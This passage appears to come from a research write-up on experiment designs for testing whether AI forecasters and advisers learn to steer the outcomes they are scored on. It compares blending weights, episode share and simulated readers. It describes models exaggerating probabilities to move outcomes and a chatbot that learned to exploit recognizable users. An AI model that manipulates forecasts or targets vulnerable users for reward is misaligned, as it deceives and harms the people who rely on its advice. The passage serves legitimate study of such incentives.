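| Can the answerer recognize when it matters? | Often, from the user's message | Not if the lottery comes after the answer | Not if the weight is hidden | Partly, from the scenario |
| Does the score depend on the result? | Sometimes | If the experimenter scores read episodes | Yes, with live scoring | Yes, with live scoring |
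| Does influence grow with reputation? | It can | Only if accuracy raises the share | Only if accuracy raises the weight | Yes, if trust can change |

Simulated people come closest to real use on most tests. Scoring doesn't help much to choose between the dials, because the experimenter can connect any of them to the score. It matters more for judging which deployed systems have an incentive to steer. For example, forecasters that train only on past questions get no reward for influencing live ones.

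The evidence on reputation is weaker than on the other tests. Neither the pension study nor the donation study varied the AI's track record. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, suggests that people may not treat advice from an opaque algorithm as evidence of a known strength, which makes a fixed weight look artificial. But participants got no feedback about accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how the weight should change after a good or bad forecast.

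### Exact formulas or lifelike people

Although blending uses an artificial mechanism, its simple formula can represent the incentive created by a very uneven readership. The earlier proof that two dials can be interchangeable for yes-or-no questions extends to any mixture of weights, as long as the answerer can't tell which one applies. Suppose an answer has no effect in half of cases, a weight of 0.3 in another 30%, and a weight of 0.55 in the remaining 20%. If the baseline is the same in every case, the best answer is the same as with a constant weight of 0.2.

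The formula can also be nonlinear. If the real decision depends on a cut-off, the formula can use the same one. For an automated loan decision, this may be more realistic than simulating a bank employee who makes choices no real employee would make.

Field results can also suggest which settings to try. A weight of 0.08, like the response of sale prices to Zillow's estimate, would put the benchmark for a 60% question at 61%. A weight of 0.37, like the response to pension advice, would put it at 74%. Plausible amounts of influence therefore cover a range in which the benchmark moves a lot. Prices and portfolios are not yes-or-no outcomes, however, so this doesn't mean those systems have such an incentive.

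The weakness of this argument is that real models aren't perfect score-maximizers, so the same incentive may affect them differently depending on the story around it. A model trained not to manipulate people might exaggerate freely when a formula moves the outcome, but hold back when investors would lose money. Or it might know enough about investors to influence them in ways a formula doesn't allow. The setting did matter when Eshuijs and colleagues cast their chatbot as a therapist.

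Simulated people let the experimenter study these differences, but only if their reactions resemble real ones. Language models playing the readers tend to vary too little. The simulation should match how many people ignore the advice and how far the others move, as well as the average reaction. Suppose people hold 40% of their savings in stocks, an AI recommends 60%, and the question is whether a person will end up with more than half in stocks. If everyone moves 37% of the way to 60%, they all reach 47.4% and nobody passes 50%. If instead 37% of people adopt the advice fully and the rest ignore it, the average is the same, but 37% of people pass 50%.

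Episode share imitates uneven readership well, since many real answers have no effect on the outcome. Its realism depends on the clues the answerer gets about whether its answer matters. A deployed model may get a real clue, such as "I manage a pension fund and have to decide today", but it wouldn't normally get a label marking which answers people will read. Such a label could produce targeting that would never occur in deployment, since a chatbot learned to exploit recognizable users even though they made up only 2% of its audience. Removing all clues can also make the experiment unrealistic, because real messages sometimes contain them. The experimenter can train some copies with no clues and others with clues as reliable as those in real messages, then compare them.

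### Matching the dial to the purpose

Blending is the best starting point for finding out whether steering grows smoothly or appears suddenly, because its leverage is exact. Once a bend appears in the results, the experimenter can repeat the settings on either side of it using simulated people with the same measured leverage. If the bend appears only with the blending formula, the way influence arises must matter as well as the amount.

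Episode share and blending work well together for a chat assistant that some people consult and partly follow. If half of users consult it and give its advice a third of the weight, the experimenter can set f to 0.5 and α to 0.33, and add the clues that users' messages would contain. This reproduces the two parts of influence in Liu and Sinchaisri's model without simulating every user.

To model a published market forecast, the experimenter needs to simulate traders, because traders react to one another as well as to the forecast. The experimenter can base these reactions on a randomized study of real people, and should keep the traders' trust in the forecaster fixed unless the experiment is about reputation.

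Even a completely artificial dial can show that a training method produces steering at a known level of influence. Suppose a model trained with a weight of 0.37 learns to answer 74% to the 60% question, while copies trained on swapped answers don't exaggerate. This would show that the training rewarded and produced the behavior, even with no real investor involved. A negative result is also easier to interpret than one from a real market, because the experimenter knows how large the reward for steering was and how often the model could have earned it.
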